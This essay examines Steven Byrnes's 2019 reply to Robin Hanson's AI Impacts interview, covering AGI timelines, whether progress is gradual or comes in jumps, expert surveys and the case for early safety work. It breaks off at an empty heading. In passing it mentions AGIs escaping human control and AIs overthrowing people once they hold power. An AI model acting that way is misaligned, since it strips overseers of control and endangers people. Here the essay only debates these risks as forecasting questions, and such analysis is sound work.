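# Steven Byrnes's 2019 reply to Robin Hanson on AGI timelines, gradual progress and early safety work

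## What did Hanson argue, and what was Byrnes answering?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do broadly the whole range of human intellectual work. Some researchers fear that people could lose control of such systems. For well over a decade, they and their critics have argued about when AGI will come, how suddenly it will come, and how much anyone can usefully do beforehand. The economist Robin Hanson discussed these questions on 5 September 2019 in an interview with Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The group published the transcript on 13 November as *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (AI Impacts, 2019). Eleven days later, the physicist Steven Byrnes replied on the forum LessWrong with *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (2019).

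Byrnes recommended the interview "highly" but disagreed with almost all of it. His reply began as a comment under the interview and grew too long. He offered it as "brainstorming conversation" and said he did not mean it as a rebuttal, so it is fair to read it as a list of places where his intuitions differ from Hanson's, some with arguments and some without.

### The two men

Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University, where he has taught since 1999. He also spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*. This is presumably what he meant when he told his interviewers that "for many years I was an AI researcher". His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of "ems", or whole-brain emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. By 2019 he had been arguing about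 AI risk for more than ten years, first with his co-blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's main argument then rested on what people now call "foom", in which one system in one place becomes overwhelmingly powerful almost at once. Hanson considered foom possible, but much less likely than Yudkowsky did.

Byrnes was new to AGI safety when he wrote the reply. He had earned a physics doctorate at Berkeley and held a postdoctoral post at Harvard. According to his career summary, he worked from 2015 to 2021 at Draper, a nonprofit laboratory near Boston, on things like atomic clocks and navigation algorithms. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* (2025), he told Liron Shapira that he had picked AGI safety as his next hobby in 2018 or 2019. He didn't have high expectations, but figured he could at least "leave comments on other people's blog posts". He has worked on it full-time since 2021 and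 is now at the Astera Institute, where he studies the safety of what he calls brain-like AGI, meaning systems whose learning algorithms work like those of the human brain.

Neither Hanson nor Byrnes defined AGI, but both were talking about something that could take over nearly all of the work people do with their minds. Hanson mostly just said "AI", while Byrnes wrote of "superhuman AGI" in one place and elsewhere called humans the only example of an AGI we have. The lack of a definition mattered little in 2019, when no system came close to meeting any of them, but it would matter more now. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) has argued that the term is no longer helpful because different listeners imagine entirely different things. Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, reported on a commentary in *Nature* whose four authors hold that today's systems already count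 as generally intelligent.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson argued that, whatever effort people are putting into AI risk, "probably now isn't the right time." He told AI Impacts that AI will be "a big fraction of the world when it shows up" and that at some point it will deserve a fair bit of effort. But he thought working on it early needs a special argument, since people who wait will know more and have more resources.

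Foom would be a special reason to work on safety early. If AGI arrives fully formed and nobody can influence it afterwards, all the useful work has to be done before it arrives, and since nobody knows when that will be, the work has to start now. Hanson accepted this reasoning but rejected the scenario. He added that many people had since distanced themselves from foom, and that he had heard few other reasons for early work.

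Hanson did discuss one candidate. He had read the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as arguing that the familiar trouble of getting an agent to serve the person who hired it becomes far worse when the agent is very smart. Hanson denied that the economics of agency shows this. Christiano answered that this had not been his point, which left Hanson "kind of baffled". Hanson made a more useful remark in passing, that even if the argument were right, it would show that the consequences of AI could be especially bad, but not that anyone must act far ahead of time. Byrnes's reply is strongest on how much the problem matters, which is a separate question from when to work on it.

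Leaving foom aside, Hanson argues that human-level AI is probably a century or more away. He also expects that progress towards it will not be very lumpy, so people will get plenty of warning. Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. He thinks most useful safety work means fixing what has gone wrong in concrete systems, which do not exist yet, so most of the effort should wait while a few people keep watch. His argument depends heavily on the claim about lumpiness, because if progress can jump, human-level AI could arrive unexpectedly next year even if the average expected date is distant.

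Late in the interview, Bergal described the work of people who expect "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built by methods much like those already in use, perhaps within 20 years. Hanson replied that he had no objection to Christiano's strategies on that assumption, but he doubted the assumption. Bergal (2019), announcing the interview, guessed that Hanson's long timelines explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk, and his reply suggests she was right.

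Most of Hanson's evidence takes the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases have turned out rather than from the details of the case itself. He looked at earlier AI booms and at innovation in other fields. The inside view forecasts from a model of how the particular thing works, and Hanson also had some inside-view evidence about the nature of intelligence. Byrnes wrote that he had his own inside-view reasons for thinking AGI could come fairly soon and that takeoff, the passage from weak to very powerful AI, could be fast (weeks or months) rather than slow (years to decades). He said he was not terribly confident in those reasons, and he did not give them, so parts of the exchange are hard to judge.

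### A hundred researchers and 100,000 fans

Hanson thought the right number of people working on AI safety was never zero, since somebody has to know enough to ask whether the time has come. Someone who read only Byrnes's post might miss this and suppose that Hanson wanted to close the field down. "A dozen could be fine", Hanson said, and one might justify 100 if their work also advanced something like decision theory. Later in the conversation he said that 100 people thinking abstractly about what might go wrong was "probably enough", and that even ten might do.

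His real complaint was about what he called mind space, the share of attention that a topic takes among people who think seriously about the future. The people working on AI risk are a tiny fraction of the world's population, but Hanson said that those who treat it as the priority are "this huge thing" among the few who are willing to think seriously about the future at all. He spoke of tens and hundreds of thousands of people who could do little about AI risk themselves and could be thinking about something else. He contrasted these "100,000 fans" with the 100 experts, partly because he feared that the fans would raise false alarms and discredit the experts.

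Hanson's figures are round numbers, and he cited no count behind them. The transcript has little outside support for them. Bergal told him that many of the other people AI Impacts had interviewed agreed that the topic took up too much mind space, but according to a correction in the published version, she was relying on private conversations. AI Impacts' *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* lists the other interviewees as Christiano, Ernest Davis, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, all of them relatively optimistic about AI. Long proposed something more measurable, which was what the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours tells talented young people to do. Hanson liked that, and said he would tell them to study the future by inventing scenarios, exploring them, and reporting what could go wrong in each and what opportunities it held.

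Byrnes only partly addressed this complaint. He listed research problems in AGI safety on which people could make progress immediately. The list is relevant to the case for waiting, but it has little bearing on the complaint about fans, because someone can agree that a hundred specialists have plenty to do and still wish that everybody else would talk about something else. When Byrnes did address the complaint, he doubted that there was another subject for them to turn to.

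### One chapter in twenty

Hanson proposed listing the scenarios, giving each one effort roughly in proportion to its probability, and then adding "some kicker for extremity of consequences". He wanted people to be tentative about the kicker because it depends on how extreme the outcomes are and how much influence anyone has along the way, and nobody knows either until they have explored a scenario in some depth.

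Hanson then said that half a dozen books on AI risk had come out in the previous few years, and he suggested a new one with a single chapter on AI risk and 19 on other scenarios. If people recommended it and invited keynote speakers on the theme, he said, attention would shift. A commenter under Byrnes's post mistakenly said that Hanson was referring to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom's book, which has about 20 chapters on large risks and only one on AI. In the transcript, Hanson is plainly proposing a new book, which would cover opportunities and uncertainties as well as disasters.

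If the 20 scenarios are equally likely and only AI risk gets a kicker, *k*, its share of the effort is *k*/(*k* + 19). With no kicker (*k* = 1), that is 5%, or one chapter. If its consequences deserve five times the weight, the share is about 21%, and at 19 times it is half the book. Hanson's rule therefore allows AI to dominate futurism. His single chapter depends on AI risk being no more likely than the other scenarios and not much worse.

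In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, Byrnes asked, "What are the other 19 chapter titles?" He could think of only two kinds of future. In one, technological development halts forever, perhaps after a nuclear winter or plague. In the other, AGI becomes central to everything people and societies do, for good and ill. He put most of the probability on the second. He assumed Hanson would want a chapter on emulations. Byrnes thought emulations very unlikely, and argued that they would not be an exception because they would eventually invent AGI themselves.

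Over the very long run, this claim is persuasive. Technology could also keep advancing without AGI ever arriving, because governments ban it permanently or because it proves too hard, but a ban would be hard to maintain forever. Hanson himself expected AI to be a big thing eventually, so he and Byrnes disagreed less about whether AGI matters in the end than the tone of the post suggests.

Byrnes's two categories would be the same whether AGI were ten years away or a thousand. Somebody in 1700 could have argued, correctly, that either technology would stop advancing or electricity would one day run through everything, and still have had no reason to spend a career on the safety of power grids. To get from "AGI will be central" to "AGI deserves most of our attention now", Byrnes also needs to show that AGI is fairly near or that choices made today will shape it. He argued for the second elsewhere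 in the post. On the first, he said only that he privately gave AGI a reasonable chance of coming within his lifetime, and the claim he was willing to defend was the weaker one that nobody knows when it will come.

The emulation example shows that the order of events also matters. Another commenter pointed out that if emulations came first, AGI might arrive as a steady extension of human intelligence, or as a tool used by a large population of human-like minds, and that this would be much less dangerous. If so, a chapter on emulations is worth having even for someone who agrees with Byrnes about the eventual outcome.

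Part of the disagreement is also about definitions. Hanson called AI risk "one relatively narrow set of scenarios". Byrnes's second category includes every future that contains AGI, and he said he would give most of his book to AGI risks, AGI opportunities and life after AGI. Those topics could fill 15 of Hanson's chapters. In the comments, someone who appears to be Byrnes partly conceded the point about definitions, saying that he defined AGI safety broadly enough to include brain-computer interfaces and that Hanson might mean something narrower.

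### Would human descendants be any better?

Hanson had a further reason for keeping the kicker small, which Byrnes's post does not discuss. Long had suggested to him that AI might be the only known danger that could destroy everything of value. Hanson called that hyperbole and pointed to value drift. He said that human values have changed enormously over history, and that each generation has had to accept that it could not control later ones. Unless someone can bound this drift, he argued, we have to model it as a random walk, which can end up arbitrarily far from its starting point. He doubted that a common human nature would limit it, especially once people can modify minds directly. AI values could drift too, but the first AIs would be built to serve our ends and fit into our world, and after that he saw no fundamental difference between machine descendants and human ones.

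Byrnes's two-way split does not answer this. AGI could be central to the whole future and still add little to the danger, if it left the future no further from our values than our great-grandchildren would have taken it anyway.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith supplied the missing reply in his essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". He separated two fears that Hanson's argument treats as one: that AIs will kill or overthrow people, and that their values will lead to a worthless future. On the first fear, Hanson expects AIs to fit into human roles and respond to the same legal and social incentives as everyone else. Carlsmith thought Hanson had not argued for this enough. Training a system to be useful in a human economy does not guarantee human-like values, and laws that protect people may stop constraining AIs once AIs hold most of the hard power.

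On the second fear, Carlsmith thought Hanson had noticed something important and uncomfortable, but he did not think it was a reason to relax about AI. If human values really would drift, even without AI, until the future was worthless by our standards, then anyone who cares about the future has to worry about value drift as well as AI, and has a reason to want more influence over the future. Carlsmith was uneasy about where that leads, since trying to control the values of future people has an ugly side, and he did not claim to have resolved the problem.

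Hanson has kept to his view. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Hanson (2025) objected that their argument "proves way too much", because it would condemn any descendants who change through training or selection. He responded to the objection that AI might change much faster by writing that cultural change is fast too, and that he was not sure why clock time should matter compared with how fast the creatures involved experience events.

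That may be right for the distant future, but it is much less convincing for people who are alive when the change happens. When values drift over ten generations, they change as people die and others grow up. If the same change takes ten years, it happens to people who are still alive, who have property and children, and who may be in the way. Hanson's argument gives a decent reason to doubt that AI is uniquely bad for the values of the far future, but it does little to shrink the kicker for the nearer danger. The accidents Byrnes went on to describe in his post, with AGIs escaping control and each year's failures worse than the last, are of that nearer kind.

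## Does progress in AI come in a few large jumps or many small steps?

Hanson's first evidence against lumpy progress came from academic citations. He told AI Impacts that most papers get few citations, and that the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total. The pattern is the same in every field, including mathematics, which people tend to think consists of a few powerful results. If citations roughly measure how much each idea contributed, research advances mostly through small contributions.

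He thought technology looked similar. He recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 and described it as "pretty smooth", with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total improvement. He thought this was because a big idea usually needs many smaller ones before it works well, which spreads its benefits over time. He admitted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat a top Go professional in 2016, was a lump. But he thought it was in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing, and he remembered a blog post arguing that AlphaGo was ahead of the trend for its date but on trend for the computing power it used.

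Hanson argued that in industry, at school and at work, most of the value of what people know lies in many specific tools, and little in the most general ones. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will bring small overall gains. He expected the same of intelligence, which he thought would have something like 100,000 small pieces unless it turns out to be fundamentally simple and has perhaps ten big ones. He suspected that people who believe in a simple essence are thinking of someone like the mathematician John von Neumann, and imagine that he must have had about five things that were better.

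### Perelman, the Wright brothers and Linux

Byrnes answered only the citation argument. In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, he pointed out that the Poincaré conjecture went unproved for about a century until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Perelman built on Richard Hamilton's ideas from the 1980s, but before his proof nobody knew whether those ideas were on the right track or how many steps remained. Similarly, nobody knew how far off powered flight was until the Wright brothers announced they had done it. Linux, by contrast, went from almost useless to extremely useful gradually and in public. Mathematics and engineering have the same citation pattern as other fields, so Byrnes concluded that the pattern shows only that academics work on many different problems.

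Byrnes was right about citations. They measure how credit is spread across papers, and can't be used to predict when the last missing piece of something will arrive. But his examples only show that surprises are possible, which Hanson had never denied. Using a theorem as an example also helps his case, because a proof is either complete or it isn't, while a locomotive can be 90% as fast as the next one. The locomotive record tracks performance over time, which citations leave out, and Byrnes doesn't answer it or the argument about tools in his post.

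Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on a search through 37 technological trends for sudden jumps ahead of the past trend. The search found ten events that each clearly brought more progress at once than the old trend would have brought in another century. The project's main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, lists 38 trends, 20 of which had at least one jump worth ten years or more of progress at the earlier rate. The share among all technologies is presumably lower, because the researchers were looking at technologies they already suspected of jumping.

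The Wright Flyer was not one of the ten. Its top speed was about 30 miles an hour, and Grace calculated that if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. The jump came in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop crossing by air at about four times the speed of the record-holding liner. AI Impacts (2015) put this at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster for 16 years, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until they had the range to make the crossing.

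So the event that surprised everyone had little effect at first. Hardly anyone was surprised by the one that had a large effect, since by 1919 a newspaper had put up a prize and several teams were preparing to fly. This supports Hanson, who expects people to get warning. But the width of the Atlantic was common knowledge, and nobody knows exactly what an AI system must be able to do before its effects increase sharply.

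Nuclear weapons would have been a better example for Byrnes. By weight, relative to TNT, explosives went from roughly half as powerful to twice as powerful over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They depended on newly discovered physics, a critical mass of material and a huge investment that began soon after people understood that such weapons were possible.

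Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was an enormous jump for short messages, which had previously taken over a week by ship. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

### Small changes with large effects

Hanson's own account of human evolution includes a jump. He deferred to the literature on how people differ from chimpanzees, and summarised the difference as the ability to accumulate innovations by copying one another. This ability required better observation and imitation, finer control of the hands and mouth, and perhaps other modest improvements. The two species' brains have "pretty much the same architecture", so he saw no sign of a big innovation in brain design. But he said these modest improvements pushed our ancestors past a threshold,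 after which humans advanced rapidly.

A reader commenting under the transcript pointed out that even if the changes to the brain were small, their effects were large, especially for chimpanzees. A laboratory that gradually improves an AI system might cross a similar threshold without realising it. To show that nobody will be taken by surprise, Hanson has to argue both that designs improve gradually and that people could recognise such thresholds in advance.

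Byrnes had a similar idea about software. People have built many things that amplify intelligence, including books, code, computers and ways of getting others to cooperate. He suggested that "AGI code version 4" might be able to make full use of them while version 3 could get very little out of them. He saw no reason to rule out a transition lasting weeks or months, and noted that even Christiano, who is known for expecting a slow takeoff, gave a fast one a 30% chance.

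The two arguments are stronger together. Human culture took many thousands of years to build up because the first people to cross the threshold had no libraries. An AI system that crossed a similar threshold would have existing books and computers to use.

Large language models (LLMs), the systems trained on vast amounts of text that underlie today's leading AI, provide a partial test, because they draw on exactly this stock of writing and code. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale. They gave each model *m* a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and fitted them to 1,324 scores using

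score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula assumes nothing about dates, yet the best models' capability rose along a fairly straight line, at about 0.55 units a year. That is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The best-fitting line has a break in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or 1.95 times as fast. Ho and colleagues link the faster progress to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although the break comes some months before those models appeared. Their method also found a break in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Still, they describe reasoning models as a paradigm shift, and even this shift made the line steeper without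 causing a sudden jump.

This is decent evidence for gradual progress in LLMs. But an average over 38 tests will hide jumps in particular skills, and smooth progress so far doesn't rule out a threshold later.

### Is there a simple core of intelligence?

*Foom & Doom 1*, which Byrnes published in June 2025, gives an inside-view case for a sudden jump, though his reasons there may differ from the ones he kept to himself in 2019. He argued that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which LLMs lack, and that people make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering. He thinks somebody will eventually find this core, and that the result will be a different kind of AI.

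Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, with about 100 million repeating units. The design has to be simple enough to fit in a small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans used this one design, without modification, to invent farming, science and rockets. Hanson concludes from the small difference in brains that there was no great innovation to find, but Byrnes thinks the essential thing must be compact because so small a difference achieved so much.

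Byrnes expects most of the difficulty to come early. An LLM gets useful quickly by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to start from nothing, and by the time it did anything impressive it would be nearly finished. He guesses that going from there to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain, would take 0–30 person-years of research. He expects the system to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most. He pictures the result as something like a million sped-up copies of von Neumann, whom Hanson had warned against using as a model of intelligence.

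Hanson had more or less answered the cortex argument six years earlier. He compared the brain to a program of 100,000 lines in which 100 lines do 90% of the work. Because the brain runs everything in parallel, those 100 lines would fill 90% of its volume, and a scientist who understood them could think the job was nearly done without understanding most of the program. *Foom & Doom 1* argues in partial reply that neuroscientists have already published some 100,000 papers on the details, so engineers who got stuck could look up the mechanisms they were missing.

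On simplicity, LLMs fit Byrnes's view better than Hanson's. Skarupke (2026), in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, noted that a modern open-source LLM is still a stack of just three components, very similar to a design from 2017. Trained on enough data, such a stack can write code, translate and do mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each ability needs its own tool. Hanson could fairly reply that the specific tools still exist in what the model has learned. He could also cite Skarupke's point that almost all the details have changed, through improvements in "a hundred different directions".

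A simple design can still take a long time to perfect. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who commented on Byrnes's post, thought a 30-page guide could convey much of how modern LLMs work, even though they took years of research to develop. He expected weaker versions of any new paradigm to come first, to run on huge computer clusters, and to be combined with LLMs. He estimated that even in Go, a system needs 30 to 300 times more computing power to advance from skilled human to strongly superhuman play.

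Byrnes replied to such arguments that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that is slow to remove, and that he couldn't see what it would be. Greenblatt suggested efficiency, because the first versions might need 1,000 times more computation than a human brain, and closing that gap would take a while.

Byrnes conceded that sudden breakthroughs which could have come many years earlier are "rather rare" in technologies with extreme profit potential. His counterexamples were a new shape of baseball bat, wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Only the last is much like what he is predicting. He also compared the missing idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found by then despite a million-dollar prize. His argument therefore rests mostly on the cortex, which shows that a powerful learning algorithm exists to be found, but the figure of 0–30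 person-years is much more speculative.

### How much is a better architecture worth?

Hanson told his interviewers that evidence about the importance of a system's architecture, or overall design, could change his mind. As an AI researcher he had noticed that papers emphasized architecture, when most good systems were good because someone had put in a lot of work. He suggested varying architecture and effort separately and measuring how much each contributed. A better architecture that gave a 10% improvement would be useful but change little, while one that gave an improvement of 10 or 100 times could suddenly put whoever found it far ahead of everyone else.

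Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar test in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measuring computation instead of human effort. They trained small language models, removing one innovation at a time, to see how much more computation the models needed to reach the same performance. Most of the innovations saved less than half the computation, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

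The big exception was the Transformer, the 2017 architecture behind modern LLMs, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. On small models, the modern Transformer needed about 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and the advantage grew as the models got larger. Extrapolating, Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77 times at the scale of 2017. For 2023, their estimates are:

| Change | Reduction in compute needed |
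|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and training data (2022) | 3.7× |
| Other innovations | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the changes in the first two rows account for 88% of the gain. The estimates for these rows are long extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and they are sensitive to how well the LSTMs were tuned. But when the researchers varied the key difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

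By Hanson's test, architecture can matter enormously. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is "more punctuated" than smooth trends suggest. But nobody suddenly became 100 times better than their competitors. Google's researchers published the Transformer, and much of its advantage appeared only as companies spent more on compute. A large change in design thus led to a gradual change in results, the reverse of the chimpanzee case.

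In Ho and colleagues' model, capability rises with the natural logarithm of training compute, multiplied by a constant of about 0.168. The Transformer's 77-fold advantage in 2017 would then be worth 0.168 × ln 77, or about 0.73 units. That is 16 months of progress at the average rate, or between nine months and two and a half years across their range of constants and growth rates. This is only a rough guide, because they estimated the constant from much later models, but it is well short of the ten years that AI Impacts required for even a moderate discontinuity.

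A single jump can also look like smooth progress in measurements. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Gundlach and colleagues showed why any such rate depends on the baseline model. If developers keep using the same kind of Transformer and only make it bigger, their efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

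Byrnes discussed this result in February 2026, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He guessed that, beyond the Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm had made training perhaps ten times more efficient since 2018. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 but takes $73 of computing to train, compared with about $43,000 for the original. He split that 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering optimisations and 8× from better data. The split is a guess, and Byrnes admitted that he had never trained an LLM. But the large share for data is plausible, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because it includes better data.

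Commenters objected that Byrnes had left too much out. One listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Another argued that training models to reason by trial and error, which Byrnes had put in a separate category, let them do things far beyond the reach of earlier models. Gundlach replied that the paper covered only 2012 to mid-2023. After the discussion, Byrnes raised his guess for the gain since the Transformer from 3–5× to 10×. The case for a few large steps is therefore much stronger for the period up to 2023 than for the years since.

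Byrnes cared about this question because it affects how fast takeoff would be. If researchers quickly get close to the best that a given approach can do, a new approach would have no long tail of improvements to slow takeoff down. He thought the history of LLMs weakly supported this. A commenter drew nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that if better software helps mainly when there is more compute, AI systems that improve their own software will soon need more hardware, and takeoff will be slower. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* acknowledges that such algorithms could support either side, depending on the rest of one's model.

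Byrnes avoids the commenter's problem by assuming that brain-like AGI will need very little compute, perhaps a single gaming graphics card even for training. The Transformer was a large jump, but it isn't a precedent for this, because it most helped the groups that could afford the most computers. A small group working in a basement would have seen only a modest improvement.

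## How far off is AGI, and can anyone say?

Gradual progress means a long wait for AGI only if many steps remain. Hanson's estimate of how many remain goes back to August 2012, when he gave a paper at a conference on probability in AI, nearly 20 years after he left the field. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that research in the areas he knew best had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in those 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

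If 20 years of progress cover 5% of the distance to AGI, the full distance takes 400 years at that rate, and 380 remain. If they cover 10%, 180 years remain. Hanson rounded this down to "at least a century", and thought it might take a great many centuries.

He kept putting the question to experts he met until 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers. Here are some of them, with the wait that each implies if progress continues at the same pace:

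| Year | Expert and subfield | Progress in 20 years | Implied further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 years |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | 180 years |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 20% | 80 years |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | under 1% | over 1,980 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz, language | 10% | 180 years |
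| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt, explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | over 3,980 years |

Hanson's sample is tiny, and a report from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving dismisses it as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". In a larger survey in 2016, machine-learning researchers answered much the same question. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated both sets of answers to estimate the time from 2020 to human-level AI. The median was 372 years for Hanson's experts and 36 years for the 107 usable answers in the larger survey.

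Hanson suggested that this was because he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. That seems to be part of the reason, since answers from the eight such people in the 2016 survey implied 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten years' experience implied 24. Perhaps veterans know better how hard the problems are. But if most of the progress was recent, veterans would also report a slower average pace, because their 20 years would include the earlier, slower ones. Some evidence for this is that 67% of the 2016 respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating.

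Hanson's own list also shows signs of this. The three people he added between July 2015 and July 2016 all told him that progress had sped up in the previous two to five years, when neural networks were becoming the dominant method in the field. He told his interviewers in 2019 that past rates are a good guide only while researchers are "in a similar regime", with similar problems and tools. By then his survey had given him some reason to think the regime had changed.

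### Why Hanson distrusted the usual forecasts

Bergal pointed out that many AI researchers give dates around 50 years away. Hanson agreed, but doubted that anyone should believe them, because the same people give different answers when the question changes. He explained this with construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about near and distant things. When people think abstractly, they tend to trust simple theories and neglect messy details. For example, someone may feel sure of eventually having a happy marriage but much less sure that their current relationship will last the week. A researcher who has worked on the same problems for 20 years knows the remaining obstacles, so Hanson preferred to ask about those.

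He was right about the inconsistency. The blogger Peter (2017), in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, quoted a survey whose respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years, but a 50% chance of automating all jobs within 120 years. Taken literally, that means people would still have jobs for 75 years after machines could do everything better. The survey itself, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), found that respondents from Asia expected human-level machines in 30 years and those from North America in 74. The gap between tasks and jobs remained in 2023, when respondents in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a survey the year before.

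None of this makes Hanson's method more reliable. A researcher who says that a field has come 5% of the way has to know where the end is, which is at least as abstract as a date. The conflict between the two kinds of estimate also disappears in the larger 2016 survey, where respondents' direct forecasts and their reports of progress so far both imply a median date of 2056.

Averaging over subfields is also a problem. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that researchers may expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce the full range of human skills. Something like this has since happened with LLMs, which came out of language processing and now explain things and draw analogies quite well. Hanson's experts had put those abilities centuries or millennia away. Robotic grasping has progressed more slowly, as Dollar's answer would suggest.

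Hanson's other outside-view argument was that people had been this excited about AI before, in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. Each time, he said, they pointed to demos that did things no machine had done. In the 1960s they thought a machine able to play chess could do anything. He had been taken in himself in 1983, when he read about new demos, quit graduate school and headed for Silicon Valley.

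This justifies distrusting demos, but it is only weak evidence that AGI is another century away, because AGI would presumably also arrive during a boom, with impressive demos. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to estimate the chance of success after *n* straight failures, gives 1/(*n* + 2), so after three failed booms the fourth would have a 1 in 5 chance. Hanson accepted that unusually high spending on AI, as a share of the economy, would make the current boom less like the earlier ones, though he wouldn't say how high it would have to be before the comparison stopped being useful.

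### Small steps over an unknown distance

Hanson saw that the lumpiness of progress affects when AGI might arrive. If it comes in one jump and the average wait is two centuries, he said, there is a 0.5% chance of it arriving next year, and "I guess we better do something". If it comes in small steps, it will take about two centuries, give or take 10%.

Neither man worked this through, but a simple model shows how strong the effect is. Suppose AGI needs *n* steps in sequence, that researchers are equally likely to complete the current step in any given year, and that the average total wait is *T* years. The chance that AGI arrives within *t* years is then

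*P* = 1 − *e*<sup>−λ</sup>(1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ<sup>*n*−1</sup>/(*n*−1)!), where λ = *nt*/*T*.

| Assumption | Chance of AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|
| One jump, average wait 200 years | 9.5% |
| Ten steps, average total wait 200 years | about 1 in 9 million |
| Ten steps, with an 80% chance that the average wait is 200 years and a 20% chance that it is 20 | about 11% |

The second row shows Hanson's strongest case, although his "10% less or 10% more" would take about 100 steps. In the third row, progress is just as gradual, but the risk is back above its starting level. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the distance is short, and each percentage point of probability given to that possibility adds about half a point to the total. Small steps are therefore reassuring only to someone who is very sure that many remain.

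Hanson acknowledged to AI Impacts that if you have no idea how close you are to a goal, the date you reach it is still fairly random. But he thought people did have an idea, because experienced researchers could look at AlphaGo and list the simplifying assumptions that had made Go easier than most real problems. He added that computers had passed the cockroach's computing power long ago, yet nobody had built a machine that could do everything a cockroach does. He wanted to see a simulated bee that could survive in a complicated world with predators and parasites, and one that only did the bee dance wouldn't impress him much.

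Byrnes disagreed with Hanson most about timelines. In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview*, he wrote that nobody knows how many revolutionary insights are missing, how quickly they will come, or how long the debugging will take. Prestigious experts had all given him different accounts of the remaining steps, and neither they nor he nor Hanson had built an AGI. He thought it unjustifiable to say that AGI was definitely not coming in the next 20 years, because people who declare that a technology definitely will or won't arrive by some date have a terrible track record.

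Byrnes then worried that he was attributing to Hanson something he hadn't said, since Hanson had only "kinda" given that impression. Byrnes's reading was mostly fair, because although Hanson never ruled out an early surprise, he did say "we know we're not close" and "it's just not soon".

I think Byrnes wins this part of the argument, but the win is limited because "nobody knows" rules out a probability of 1 in 9 million while remaining compatible with both 2% and 50%. Byrnes privately thought AGI had a reasonable chance of arriving within 10 or 20 years, or at least within his lifetime, though he doubted he could defend this view to anyone else. Hanson fairly asked people in that position how often insiders see radical potential in their own field and ask others to fund it, and how often they are right.

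### Crying wolf

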